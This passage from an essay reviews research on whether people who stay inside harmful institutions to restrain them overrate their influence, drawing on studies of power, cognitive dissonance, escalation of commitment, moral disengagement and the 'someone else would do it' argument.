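Klusowski and colleagues did not test power, so they did not refute Fast, but their results make it riskier to infer what people believe about their control from what they like to do. Researchers have also had trouble repeating some other effects of making people feel powerful. Cusack and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and conceptual replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, retested a claim that making people feel powerful improves their golf and darts. With 603 participants, they found a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is close to zero. Lammers and co-authors suggest that recalling power affects people only if an example comes to mind easily, and that this may explain some of the failed replications. That is possible, but it doesn't justify relying heavily on Fast's result.

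In laboratory and field studies, Brion and Anderson (2013, *The loss of power*) found that powerful people were more likely to overestimate how strongly others were allied with them. Those who did so obtained fewer resources, were left out of alliances more often, and lost power. An insider who counts the chief executive as an ally may be making the same mistake, and may rely on that support until it fails.

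### People say yes more often than we expect

Other researchers have found the opposite bias. Bohns and Flynn (2013), in *Underestimating Our Influence over Others at Work*, argue that employees tend to underrate their influence, even over their bosses. In their earlier experiments, participants estimated how many strangers they would have to ask before one agreed to lend them a phone, fill in a questionnaire or give to charity. They then made the requests, and strangers were about twice as likely to say yes as the participants had expected.

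Bohns and two other colleagues later replaced the harmless favours with a request to vandalise a library book. Many people protested but agreed because they felt unable to refuse. The people asking had again expected more refusals. Bohns and Flynn explain that people who ask for something pay too little attention to how awkward it is to say no.

An older experiment by Daniel Gilbert and Edward Jones shows that people can easily miss their own influence. Participants asked someone political questions and pressed a button to tell that person whether to read a liberal or a conservative answer. Although participants had chosen the answers themselves, they took them as a sign of what the person really thought.

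Bohns and Flynn apply their argument to wrongdoing at work. An employee who assumes a protest will have no effect may keep quiet, or may go to outsiders without first trying a manager who would have listened. So some insiders could probably restrain their institutions more than they do. Insiders may also overlook the influence they have when they go along. An official who says yes in a meeting and saves his objections for later, as Cooper did, may not consider that his yes makes it harder for the next person to say no.

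This makes Thomson's effectiveness trap look worse. An insider who stays silent to save influence for later may underrate what an objection would achieve today and overrate what the saved influence will achieve next year. These errors are opposite, but both give the insider a reason to say nothing now.

### An insider facing a superior

Bohns and Flynn accept that people sometimes overrate their influence, and they propose five conditions that could weaken or reverse the usual tendency to underrate it. Their proposals are largely predictions, with some supporting evidence from other research, but they are useful for working out what to expect of an insider.

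Whether people overrate their influence depends partly on whether they compare themselves with others. Bohns and Flynn expect a manager to underestimate how much he could improve a struggling employee, but to claim that he would do it better than the average manager. Insiders who say they have a restraining effect are comparing themselves with whoever would replace them, which suggests that they would overrate their influence.

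Whether people overrate their influence also depends on how much they have. In a study by Francesca Gino and colleagues, people who had a lot of control over a timer that kept blanking their computer screens thought they had much less than they did. They argue that people tend to underrate their control when it is high and overrate it when it is low. Bohns and Flynn think people have little influence over someone who is under many competing pressures. A stranger asked to lend a phone in the street has nobody else urging them to refuse, but a chief executive who hears an insider's objection has also heard from investors, customers and other staff, most of whom may want the product released.

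Insiders may instead underrate their influence, because people underrate social pressure and a subordinate can use little else on a boss. An insider may therefore underestimate the effect of a plain request. But people tend to overrate rewards and punishments, and a threat to resign is more like a punishment. An insider might expect too much of it, even if Hirschman was right that it is the dissenter's strongest weapon.

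The other two conditions matter less here. People who regard others as objects or machines may overrate their control over them, but few insiders see their bosses that way. Culture makes some difference. People in China predicted strangers' answers more accurately than Americans did, but both groups expected more refusals than they got.

Whether insiders overrate or underrate their influence probably depends on what they ask for. In the experiments, people made small requests face to face and got an answer at once. Asking a manager for a meeting, another week of testing or an extra paragraph in a report is much the same, and insiders may well underestimate their chances. But a manager asked to cancel the product can promise to think about it, consult people who disagree and refuse by email a month later, with little of the embarrassment that makes strangers agree. Insiders are more likely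 to overestimate their chances with a request like this, especially if a run of successful small requests has made it seem achievable.

### From influence to restraining effect

As a formula, an insider's restraining effect is:

restraining effect = P(harm if she leaves and someone replaces her) − P(harm if she stays)

Suppose that an insider reviews a risky product before its release. She believes it has a 50 per cent chance of seriously hurting people if she leaves and a 30 per cent chance if she stays. In fact, the risk is 42 per cent if she stays and 45 per cent if her likely successor takes over. The table, in which P stands for probability, gives her restraining effect as she believes it to be, as it actually is, and as it would be with two other possible successors.

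| | Risk if she leaves | Risk if she stays | Restraining effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she believes | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Her likely successor | 45% | 42% | 3 points |
| A much worse successor | 60% | 42% | 18 points |
| A slightly better successor | 40% | 42% | −2 points |

She has overestimated her effect by 17 points. Twelve of those points come from overestimating how safe the product is with her there. The other five come from underrating her successor, who would also read the test results and object to some of them. The research on shared credit applies mainly to the first mistake, and the tendency to think oneself better than average applies mainly to the second.

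If her successor would be much worse, perhaps someone who would scrap the reviews, her effect is 18 points, close to the 20 she believed in. But she is no more persuasive, and the risk with her in the post is still 42 per cent. She would be roughly right about how much her staying matters but quite wrong about how safe she has made the product. Whether a worse successor justifies doing a harmful job is a separate, moral question.

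She usually can't know who her successor will be. If there is a four in five chance of the likely successor and a one in five chance of the much worse one, the average risk after she leaves is 48 per cent. Staying lowers that by 6 points, twice as much as if the likely successor were certain to get the job. She might therefore learn more by finding out who would replace her than by going over her old victories. The way she leaves could also change the result. If a public warning on her way out would cut the risk under her likely successor from 45 to 41 per cent, staying would make things slightly worse, since the risk if she stays is 42 per cent.

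A small effect can still be a good reason to stay. If the product could kill thousands of people, cutting the risk by 3 points may do more good than anything else she could do with her career. But she should weigh 3 points, not 20, against whatever her work contributes to the company's other products.

The formula also shows why claims that add up to more than 100 per cent aren't always mistaken. Shares of the work can't add up to more than the whole, but several people can each have made the difference. Suppose a committee of five votes three to two to delay a launch. Each of the three can truthfully say that the launch would have gone ahead if they had voted the other way. If all five vote for the delay, no single vote was needed, and someone who did a great deal of work on the case may have had no restraining effect. Even in the close vote, a member had an effect only if a replacement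 would have voted differently.

### Why experience seldom corrects the error

Years of experience may not teach an insider how much effect she has, because she mostly sees her own access. She knows right away how often the chief executive asks for her opinion and whether he nods while she gives it. The decision may come months later, after many other people have given their opinions too. It is easy to mistake the meeting for the result, much as Thomson enjoyed being his boss's "favorite dove". The lobbyists who had worked in Congress or lived near Washington were well placed to get meetings, and they claimed more success than other lobbyists but didn't win more often.

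Access has some value, since nobody can persuade a person who won't see them. One activity in the study by Lyons and colleagues, contacting federal agencies, was associated with actual success. Lobbyists who did this, usually as well as contacting members of Congress, rated their success higher and also won more often. The researchers can't say whether the contact helped or whether lobbyists contacted agencies mainly when they already had a good chance of winning.

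An insider's success rate can even improve as her influence declines. She learns which requests her boss will grant, and she may stop making the others. If she used to ask for ten changes a year and got four, and now asks for three and gets them all, her success rate has risen from 40 to 100 per cent while the number of changes has fallen from four to three. Her boss may also have begun consulting her mainly when he already wants a reason to delay. To her, both developments look like growing trust.

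Lyons and colleagues found that the average rating from all the lobbyists on one side correlated more strongly with the real outcome (0.63) than an individual lobbyist's rating did (0.37). Averaging smooths out individual mistakes, so any one colleague would not necessarily have been a better judge. But the result suggests that an insider could learn something by asking several people who wanted the same outcome whether they think they got it. She could learn less from them about what would have happened without her.

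That is the harder problem, because no one can observe a harm that did not happen. If the insider in the example is right about the risk if she stays in her job, the product has a 70 per cent chance of hurting nobody. If she is wrong, the chance is still 58 per cent. A safe release is the more likely result either way, and she will be tempted to count it as a success.

In principle, she could compare releases she reviewed with releases her successor reviewed. To detect a true difference between 42 and 45 per cent by the usual statistical standards, she would need about 4,300 releases of each kind. Even the 20-point difference she believes in would take about 90 of each. But she may review only a few dozen products in her career, and her successor won't review any until she leaves.

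## Does having stayed make people defend staying?

An insider who can't tell whether she has restrained anything still has to decide whether to stay. Each year she stays gives her more of her own conduct to account for, and that alone may change what she believes. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people who act against their opinions can ease the discomfort by changing them. Research on escalation of commitment suggests that people put more into a failing course of action if they chose it themselves. Either tendency would make a long-serving insider a poor judge of whether to stay. But much of the fame of both ideas comes from experiments that later researchers have had trouble repeating.

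### A dollar to call a dull hour fun

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested the theory on 71 male students at Stanford. (This is James Carlsmith, not Joe.) Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off, and another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then said that an assistant normally told the next participant how enjoyable the tasks were, but couldn't come that day. He offered some students $1 and others $20 to stand in. The next participant, who was secretly working for the researchers, said that a friend had found the experiment boring. Most of the students assured her that it was very interesting.

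Afterwards, an interviewer who seemed unconnected to the experiment asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. Students who had not been asked to lie gave an average rating of −0.45. Those who had lied for twenty dollars averaged −0.05, and those who had lied for one dollar averaged +1.35.

Festinger and Carlsmith explained this with a simple ratio:

dissonance = D / (D + C)

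D stands for everything that conflicts with what the person said, such as his memory of the pegs, and C for everything that fits with it, such as the payment. Suppose the conflict counts for 4. If the payment counts for 1, dissonance is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If the payment counts for 12, dissonance falls to 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25. Twenty dollars was a good enough reason to tell a small lie. A student who had lied for one dollar needed another way to make sense of the lie, and could decide that the tasks hadn't been so bad.

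The one-dollar students might instead have persuaded themselves by arguing harder. To check, the researchers recorded the conversations and had two people rate them without knowing how much each student had been paid. If anything, the twenty-dollar students were slightly more persuasive.

The theory predicts that an insider who took a pay cut to join should feel more pressure to find the work worthwhile than a colleague who stays for a large salary. The well-paid colleague can tell himself that he is there for the money and go on thinking that the work does harm. The insider who took the pay cut could also reduce the conflict by exaggerating how much she restrains the place, which is an insider's usual reason for being there. The measurement closest to this case in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment gave one of the weaker results. They had told the students that the lie was needed for research,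 so a student could feel better by deciding that the research was important. The one-dollar students rated its scientific value higher than the twenty-dollar students did, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

The main result was not strong either. It came from 20 students per group, after the researchers had dropped 11 of the original 71, seven of them from the one-dollar group. Two of those seven had told the woman the truth, one had refused the money, and one had demanded her phone number so that he could explain. Dropping such people leaves those who found the lie easier to tell and perhaps easier to believe.

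### What 39 laboratories found

Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of money. They asked students to write in favour of a policy the students opposed, and reminded some of them that they were free to refuse. Only the students who had been told to write could blame the experimenter. An insider who could resign at any time is more like the students who agreed freely, so it matters whether free choice has the effect the theory predicts.

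Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this so far in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 experiment with only ten people in each group. In most of the laboratories, students had five minutes to write arguments for raising their own tuition fees, which they believed a university committee would read. Experimenters told one group to begin. They reminded another group that taking part was voluntary and had them sign a form. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to consider. Most of the students had given their opinion of the fee increase in a survey at least a week earlier.

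| | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change since the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for it, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for it, told to | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Students who heard the reminder felt much freer, but it had no detectable effect on their opinions. Earlier reviews of this method had estimated its average effect at 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. The new data are consistent with an effect of choice of at most about 0.1 standard deviations.

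Writing arguments for the policy left students about half a point more favourable to it than students who had written about something else, whether or not they had felt free to refuse, though they still firmly opposed it.

Dissonance might explain this smaller effect, since both groups who argued against their own opinion said they felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the third group. However, the theory holds that discomfort drives the change of opinion, and among the students who had agreed freely, those who felt worst were the least favourable to the policy afterwards. Perhaps the students with the strongest opinions both felt worst and moved least. Dissonance may also have had little to do with it, and people who spend five minutes looking for arguments may just find one or two they think are good.

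Defenders of the theory replied that even the students who had been told to write felt moderately free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that nine earlier studies had reported support for the theory even though such students had felt freer in them. They agreed that the failure of one method can't refute the whole theory. But they listed about a hundred earlier experiments that had used the method. Most had 25 people or fewer in each group, and none had a plan registered in advance, which would have made it harder to adjust the analysis until it gave the expected answer.

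So there is little reason to think that insiders come to believe in their work because they are free to leave it. The better-supported worry is about insiders whose job includes making the institution's case. Colleagues gave this work to the officials who doubted the Vietnam War. James Thomson still had doubts after he put together *Why Vietnam*, as one would expect of most people if the effect is this small. Nobody has measured how writing such arguments for five years affects people, who would also hear the best opposing arguments during that time.

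### Judges who opposed slavery and enforced it

The legal scholar Robert Cover applied dissonance theory to whole careers in *Justice Accused* (1975). He studied American judges before the Civil War who thought slavery was wrong but still sent people back to it. Lemuel Shaw, the chief justice of Massachusetts, ruled in 1836 that a six-year-old girl called Med was free, because the woman who claimed to own her had brought her into the state. In 1851 he refused to release Thomas Sims, who had escaped from Georgia, and the authorities shipped Sims back. Joseph Story and John McLean of the United States Supreme Court also condemned slavery but upheld the laws on returning fugitives.

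Cover expected such a judge to try to ease the conflict between his convictions and his conduct, and he found signs of this in the written opinions. The judges raised the stakes of obeying the law, for instance by warning that the Union depended on it. They described the law as mechanical, so that their own judgement hardly came into it. They also assigned responsibility to the legislature or to the men who had written the Constitution. Cover argued that these habits tended to appear together, where the conflict was sharpest.

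If Cover was right, the judges changed their view of how much freedom they had, without having to change their minds about slavery. They described themselves as if, like the students whom the experimenter had simply told to write, they had no choice.

Some evidence suggests that they exaggerated. In 1854 Wisconsin's supreme court declared the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 unconstitutional, and the federal Supreme Court did not overrule it until 1859. So when Shaw decided the Sims case, a judge could still have found legal grounds for releasing Sims, even if the release might not have survived an appeal. Shaw could reasonably think himself bound by the Supreme Court's statements about an earlier fugitive law, but other judges considered the question open.

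Showing that dissonance caused the exaggeration is harder. Judicial opinions are public, and abolitionists were attacking these judges for their rulings, so even a judge who felt no inner conflict had reason to say that his hands were tied. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who reviewed Cover's book, blamed the judges' theory of law. He thought that they had looked for law in explicit rules and settled intentions, and so had overlooked principles of liberty in the Constitution that weighed against the slave-catchers. If so, their mistake was honest, although convenient. Cover also had no later opinions from any judge who followed the abolitionist Wendell Phillips's advice to resign if he could not in conscience enforce such laws.

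The theory also fits many different reactions, since psychologists have proposed that people can ease dissonance by changing their opinion, denying responsibility or deciding that the matter is trivial. Sleegers and colleagues warn that with so many options, the theory may become impossible to refute. It would have fitted Shaw just as well if he had decided that slavery was tolerable after all. Cover's book is therefore better evidence of how conscientious people talk about their part in a wrong than of what goes on in their minds.

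Their defence was nearly the opposite of the one that restraining insiders usually give. Shaw maintained that he could do nothing, while Robert McNamara maintained that he could still influence the President. An insider may use both defences, citing her influence when asked why she stays and her powerlessness when asked about what the institution did last month. Each can be true of a different decision, but if she uses both for the same decision, she should work out which she believes.

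### Putting more money into a failing choice

In *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the organisational psychologist Barry Staw had business students play the financial vice-president of a company with research money to spend. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get the first $10 million. The others read that a predecessor had chosen. Each student then saw figures showing that the chosen division had since done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

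Students who had made the first choice themselves, and then learned that it had turned out badly, gave that division about $13 million on average. The other three groups averaged between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Students who had inherited a failing choice gave it about as much as others gave a successful one, so bad news alone did not explain the extra money. Staw concluded that people responsible for a failure were trying to justify their original decision. This is close to what Thomson had called "human ego investment".

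People might also stay with their first choice because they liked it better to begin with. A student who picks consumer products probably thinks they have better prospects, and one bad report needn't change his mind. In 2012 Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled the research on escalation and examined this possibility among many others. According to *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023), they found that preferring the original option had a small effect, too small to fully explain the effect of responsibility. But they also compared studies in which people made the first decision themselves with studies that assigned it to them, and found no difference in escalation. This is a problem for Staw's explanation, since people should feel a stronger need to justify a choice they actually made.

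Attempts to replicate Staw's experiment have failed more often than they have succeeded. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, used only his crucial condition, in which people learn that their own choice has failed. They found no escalation. Some participants cut the failing division's funds, and others gave the two divisions about the same amount. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, also found no escalation among their 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a page in a public record of replications, lists the Białek study as a failure and a 2022 attempt as mixed. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports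 partial support for Staw's findings on personal responsibility.

The poker-like experiments in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* are somewhat better evidence for the effect of responsibility, because players could win or lose real money. In the first, 51 people at a German university played 100 rounds against a computer. As the shared cards turned up, they decided whether to pay to see the next one or drop out. In half the rounds, the computer had already made some of the bets for them. Players were more likely to keep betting after their own earlier bets than after the computer's. In the two later experiments, they were also more likely to continue after their own bets than after bets an algorithm had chosen as the best available, which suggests that responsibility made their decisions worse.

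The stakes in the experiments were low, with a top bonus of 7.80 euros. Players who had not made the earlier bets made the opposite mistake more often, dropping out of hands worth playing. If the same is true of jobs, an insider who chose her post may stay too long, but one who was transferred into it, or who took over someone else's project, may give up too early. An outsider who has never invested anything in the institution isn't automatically the better judge.

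### Reasons to persist that need no self-deception

Most researchers who study escalation look for flaws in the decision maker's reasoning. Sleesman and colleagues complained that researchers had concentrated on the project and the decision maker's psychology and neglected social and structural causes. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) examined a possible social cause by asking whether other people reward persistence.

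The researchers recruited 3,888 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of the 2,620 who passed comprehension checks. In the first, participants read about a chief executive whose company had nearly finished developing a product when a competitor launched a better one. They thought the executive had more integrity and goodwill if he finished the product than if he cut his losses. In the second, participants could send money to someone who had faced the same decision. They knew that the amount would triple and that the recipient would choose how much to return. They sent 60 per cent of their money if the recipient had persisted and 47 per cent if not.

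The trust was partly deserved, since in the third experiment people who persisted said they would return 35 per cent of what they received, compared with 31 per cent for those who gave up. People also persisted about as often when they knew nobody would see, so they were not doing it only to impress others. Dorison and colleagues suggest that they may have absorbed other people's standards long before the experiment.

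Colleagues may therefore trust an insider more because she stayed through a bad year, and may listen to her more the year after. If so, she isn't deceiving herself when she counts her past loyalty as a reason to expect more influence. But the executive in the story was wasting his own company's money, and the experiments did not test whether people also trust someone who persists with work that harms outsiders. Staying may make an insider more credible with management while reducing her credibility with everyone else.

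Her years in the post may also have made her better at restraining the institution. She knows which official reads the safety reports and which engineer will explain what they leave out. A successor would need years to learn this, and a different employer would have little use for it. She can't get those years back by staying, so it would be a mistake to stay merely because of them. But what she learned in them is still useful as long as she stays.

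Pay works similarly. Suppose an employee has worked for three years towards shares worth $400,000, which she receives only if she completes a fourth. Economists call the three years a sunk cost, because no decision can bring them back, but she will still gain the shares if she stays and lose them if she leaves. A civil servant two years short of a full pension is in the same position. Either of them can weigh the money without self-deception. Whether it justifies another year of harmful work is a moral question. The employee deceives herself only if she thinks she is staying for the public good when she would have left without the shares.

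Longer-serving people can also be more likely to believe in staying even if nobody changes their mind, because those who don't believe in it leave sooner. For example, 100 people with doubts about an institution might join it, half of them thinking they can do good there. If 5 per cent of these hopeful people and 30 per cent of the others leave each year, about 39 of the hopeful and 8 of the others remain after five years. The share who believe in staying has risen from 50 to 82 per cent, and an outsider who met only those who remained might well conclude that working there had changed their minds. Festinger and Carlsmith made a related point about an earlier experiment on rewards, in which some participants had refused to say what the researcher wanted. More people complied when the reward was larger, so those who complied for larger and smaller rewards were not comparable groups. To find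 out whether staying changes people, a researcher would have to follow the same people from the start, including those who leave.

### From investing money to keeping a job

Insiders may be either less or more prone to escalation than the people in these experiments. Staw's students read figures showing that one division had failed, while an insider rarely gets such a clear report on her restraining effect. She may stay because she sincerely can't tell whether she is failing, in which case she isn't escalating. But vague evidence also makes it easier for her to see what she would like to see.

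The students also had to make a new decision about where the money should go. An insider can keep her job without deciding anything, and she may stay for years without asking herself whether she should. That would be inertia, which involves no need to justify the past. Escalation would mean putting more in as things got worse, for instance by turning down other offers or by defending the institution in public when she used to keep quiet. A person who works the same hours for another year on the same terms may be persisting without escalating.

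The students lost nothing by stopping, but an insider who leaves may lose her income, her friends at work and her standing in her profession. These losses give honest people a reason to stay, so the fact that insiders stay longer than critics think they should is weak evidence of bias. The prospect of these losses can also tempt insiders to deceive themselves into thinking they should stay, a motive the laboratory could not reproduce.

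Staw's participants were also students playing a role, not people doing their own jobs. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon studied a working organisation and found conditional support for one remedy, which is to have someone other than the original decision maker make the later decisions. This suggests that responsibility for a first decision can matter at work too.

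If having chosen the job does matter, the insiders most at risk are those who took it to restrain the institution and told their friends so. They resemble the students who picked the division themselves. Someone who joined for ordinary reasons and began to object only when the institution changed never made the choice that is now turning out badly, though both kinds of insider may make the same argument for working from within. To learn whether the choice affects the judgement of someone who joined to restrain the institution, a researcher would have to compare her with a newcomer of similar ability and opinions who knew everything she knows about the post and was deciding whether to accept it.

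## When is "someone worse would do it" a reason, and when is it an excuse?

An insider can defend staying without pointing to anything she has changed. She can argue that if she left, someone with fewer scruples would take the job and do the same work. Any estimate of her restraining effect depends partly on whether this replacement argument is true. Sometimes it plainly is, but it is also comforting to believe about a harmful job and hard to check while she stays.

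### Eight ways to avoid blaming oneself

Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's name for the ways people switch off self-criticism while doing harm. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) argued that people usually keep to their own standards because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't. They can do harm without giving up those standards if they describe the act, their part in it, its effects or its victims in a way that leaves them nothing to feel guilty about. Bandura listed eight ways of doing this, and the table shows how each might sound at a company whose electric heaters sometimes catch fire.

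| Mechanism | What an employee might say |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | "These heaters keep poor families warm." |
| Euphemistic labelling | "We had nine thermal events last winter." |
| Advantageous comparison | "Our rival's heaters burn down twice as many houses." |
| Displacement of responsibility | "The director signed it off." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | "Forty of us worked on that design." |
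| Distortion of consequences | "Most of the fires only scorch the carpet." |
| Dehumanisation | "You can't reason with those animals on the complaints line." |
| Attribution of blame | "They shouldn't have left it on overnight." |

Bandura took many of his examples from wars, massacres and executions, but people use the same devices in offices. *Why Employees Do Bad Things* (Moore, Detert and colleagues, 2012) mentions corrupt organisations whose staff call anyone who colludes a "team player", and people who steal from a large, profitable employer and call it a victimless crime. Personnel Today, reporting on research led by Roberta Fida, gives an example closer to the replacement argument: "it's not as bad as what our competitors are doing".

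An insider who uses the replacement argument may be relying on several of these mechanisms at once, by comparing herself with someone worse, playing down her own part because the harm would happen anyway, and giving the job a moral purpose. Bandura thought that moral purpose, sanitised language and flattering comparisons were the most powerful set, because people who use them can come to feel proud of what they are doing. He also distrusted the reasoning behind lesser-evil arguments. Someone who defends violence this way has to judge that peaceful methods would fail and that the violence will prevent more suffering than it causes, and people easily get such predictions wrong. The insider has to make similar predictions, that leaving would achieve little and that her successor would do more harm.

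Her argument could still be true. The rival's heaters may burn down twice as many houses, and a person can use a true statement to stop feeling guilty as easily as a false one. A critic who says "that's just moral disengagement" has described how the insider may be using the argument, but to judge whether it is true, he still has to find out who would replace her.

### Does the excuse come before the act?

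Moore and colleagues wrote a short questionnaire to measure how readily adults disengage. It asks how far they agree with general statements, such as that people can't be blamed for doing something technically wrong when all their friends do it too. High scorers reported more unethical behaviour of their own, and their supervisors and co-workers also reported more misconduct by them. When researchers presented them with the choice, high scorers were more likely to choose fraud or to make a self-serving decision at work. The scores predicted misconduct better than measures of empathy, manipulativeness or skill in moral reasoning.

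But a high score might result from misconduct. Someone who has padded their expenses for years has a motive to decide that everyone does it. Moore and colleagues measured the scores separately from the behaviour, which rules out some simpler explanations, but a person could have acquired both the habit and the excuses long before filling in the form. The scale is also of little use for assessing conscientious people. An insider who would never cheat on her expenses would probably score low but could still be quite wrong about her successor. Ogunfowora et al. (2021) pooled studies of moral disengagement at work and found that euphemisms had a stronger link with misconduct than moral justification did. They suggested that moral justification might matter more where people have to come up with a rationale for what they did, and insiders often have to.

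*Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) tested whether an excuse can cause an act by giving some people the excuse before they chose. In the experiment, 2,369 people in Germany chose between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train. The flight produced more than seven times as much carbon dioxide. For a randomly chosen fifth of the participants, the researchers carried out one of their choices, either paying them the money they had saved or funding an equivalent cut in emissions. Participants who first read that the plane would fly anyway and that someone else might take the seat if they didn't chose the flight 5.5 percentage points more often than those who had read nothing. The same excuse had a similar but less certain effect on the choice of a cheap T-shirt over an organic one, and no clear effect on the choice of apples.

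So an excuse can come before a choice and change it. But another group read that the seat might stay empty if they didn't take it, and their rate of choosing the flight also rose, by 12.1 points. Both excuses made people more likely to fly, even though they rest on opposite predictions about whether someone else would take the seat. Both also made people expect more of the others to fly, although the message about the empty seat implied the opposite. Telling people only that both the plane and the train would run had no clear effect. Many participants seem to have wanted an excuse to take the cheap flight and to have cared little which one they were given.

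### Glover's bandits and Williams's chemist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that his country would do better not to sponsor such research, but says that if he doesn't do it, someone else will. Glover points out that if this is a good defence, it is hard to think of a job it would not defend, since someone will also fill the post of hired assassin or police torturer.

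People often confuse "someone worse would do it" with the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover answered the second claim with an example. A hundred bandits come upon a hundred villagers, who each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit empties one bowl, each has clearly taken one villager's lunch. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a difference that any villager could notice. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm to each villager, and that a hundred of these fractions equal the harm of taking one whole lunch. An engineer who did a thousandth of the work on a dangerous product therefore can't dismiss her part as too small to matter.

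The bean example doesn't settle the scientist's case, because if another person would do exactly the same work, his refusal saves nobody. Glover accepted that someone who judges acts by their results must sometimes agree with the scientist. He thought such cases were rarer than people suppose, because taking the job has side effects. It may change the person who does the work, for example, or encourage others to take similar jobs.

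Two years earlier, Bernard Williams had described the version that insiders use. George, a chemist who hates chemical weapons, badly needs work and could get a job in a weapons laboratory. If he turns it down, a keener man will take it and speed up the research. Judged by results, George should accept. Williams objected that this reasoning treats the convictions George has built his life around as one more item to add up. He thought George could be right about the keener man and still reasonably refuse.

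There are therefore two arguments, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. A person who says that someone *worse* would do the job claims to be doing good by taking it, while a person who says only that someone *else* would do it claims, at most, to be doing no extra harm. Suppose an insider says that her successor would be worse, and then, when a friend asks how she knows, replies that the product will come out whatever she does. She has given up the claim that justified her staying, and her new argument would equally justify anyone who stayed for the salary.

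### Mice, donations and the last person to refuse

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people €10 to let a healthy young mouse be killed with gas. Of those who decided alone, 46 per cent accepted. In other sessions a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In those sessions, 72 per cent of the sellers were willing to take €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

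Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, found a simpler explanation. The people who decided alone had chosen once, while the bargainers had played ten rounds and counted as willing if they gave way in any round. Bartling and colleagues repeated the comparison, replacing the mouse with a donation for a leprosy patient's operation. With one round, 41 per cent of those deciding alone and 42 per cent of the bargainers would give up the donation for 10 Swiss francs or less. With ten rounds, the figures were 69 and 75 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The bargainers in both studies also lacked the excuse that someone else would do it, since either of them could have saved the mouse or the donation by refusing. The experiments do suggest that people who face the same temptation ten times are more likely to give in at least once, and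 an insider may face the same temptation every month.

A later experiment tested the replacement argument much more directly. Falk and Szech (2017), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, put people in groups of eight with eight mice. Each could take €10 or refuse it, without knowing what the others were doing, and if even one of them took the money, all eight mice died. This time 59 per cent took it. Falk and Szech expected a person to take the money if

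u − p × c > 0

where u is what the money is worth to them, c is what the deaths would cost them morally, and p is the chance, as they see it, that their own refusal would save the mice. Suppose that someone values €10 at 10 and the death of one mouse at 15. Deciding alone, she refuses. Suppose also that eight deaths would cost her 60. If she thinks there is an even chance that the other seven will all refuse, the expected cost of taking the money is 30, and she still refuses. If she puts the chance at 10 per cent, the cost falls to 6 and she takes it.

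People who thought they were unlikely to make the difference took the money more often. About half of them put their chance above 10 per cent. But if each of the other seven had a 59 per cent chance of taking the money, the chance that all seven would refuse was about 0.2 per cent, so the excuse was better founded than most of them realised. Yet every mouse in the groups died, compared with 46 per cent when people decided alone. Each person could truthfully say that refusing would almost certainly save nothing, and this was true because so many of the others were in the same position.

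Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) published the mouse experiment as their main result under the same title. In the earlier version, Falk and Szech also describe an experiment with donations to children with cancer. Forty per cent of people deciding alone kept €10 instead of giving €15. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled everyone's donation, 58 per cent took the money. When group members chose in turn and knew what the earlier ones had done, 72 per cent took it, and once anyone had, hardly anyone after them refused. Falk and Szech then asked 87 people with nothing at stake to predict the choices. Their predictions were very similar to the participants' own, so participants who reasoned that someone else would take the money seem to have sincerely believed it, rather than bending their beliefs to excuse a selfish choice. In the mouse experiment, about 18 per cent of those who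 thought their refusal had no chance of saving anything refused anyway.

A clear social norm may make the excuse harder to use. In a 2017 draft of *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir reported that people did not use the replacement excuse for an act that a social norm marked as immoral, but were more inclined to use it where no such norm existed. In the published version (2023), they say more cautiously that their data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

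In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman found that people can recognise a norm and break it anyway. In their markets, every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines, and most participants considered it wrong to profit this way. Some markets limited how much each person could trade, so anyone who held back reduced the total traded. In these markets, 16 or 32 per cent of people tried to make trades that would earn them only a few cents, depending on the limit. When any trader could step in for any other, 83 per cent tried. Participants judged the trading about equally inappropriate in all the markets. Traders also became more active when the researchers led them to expect others to be more active.

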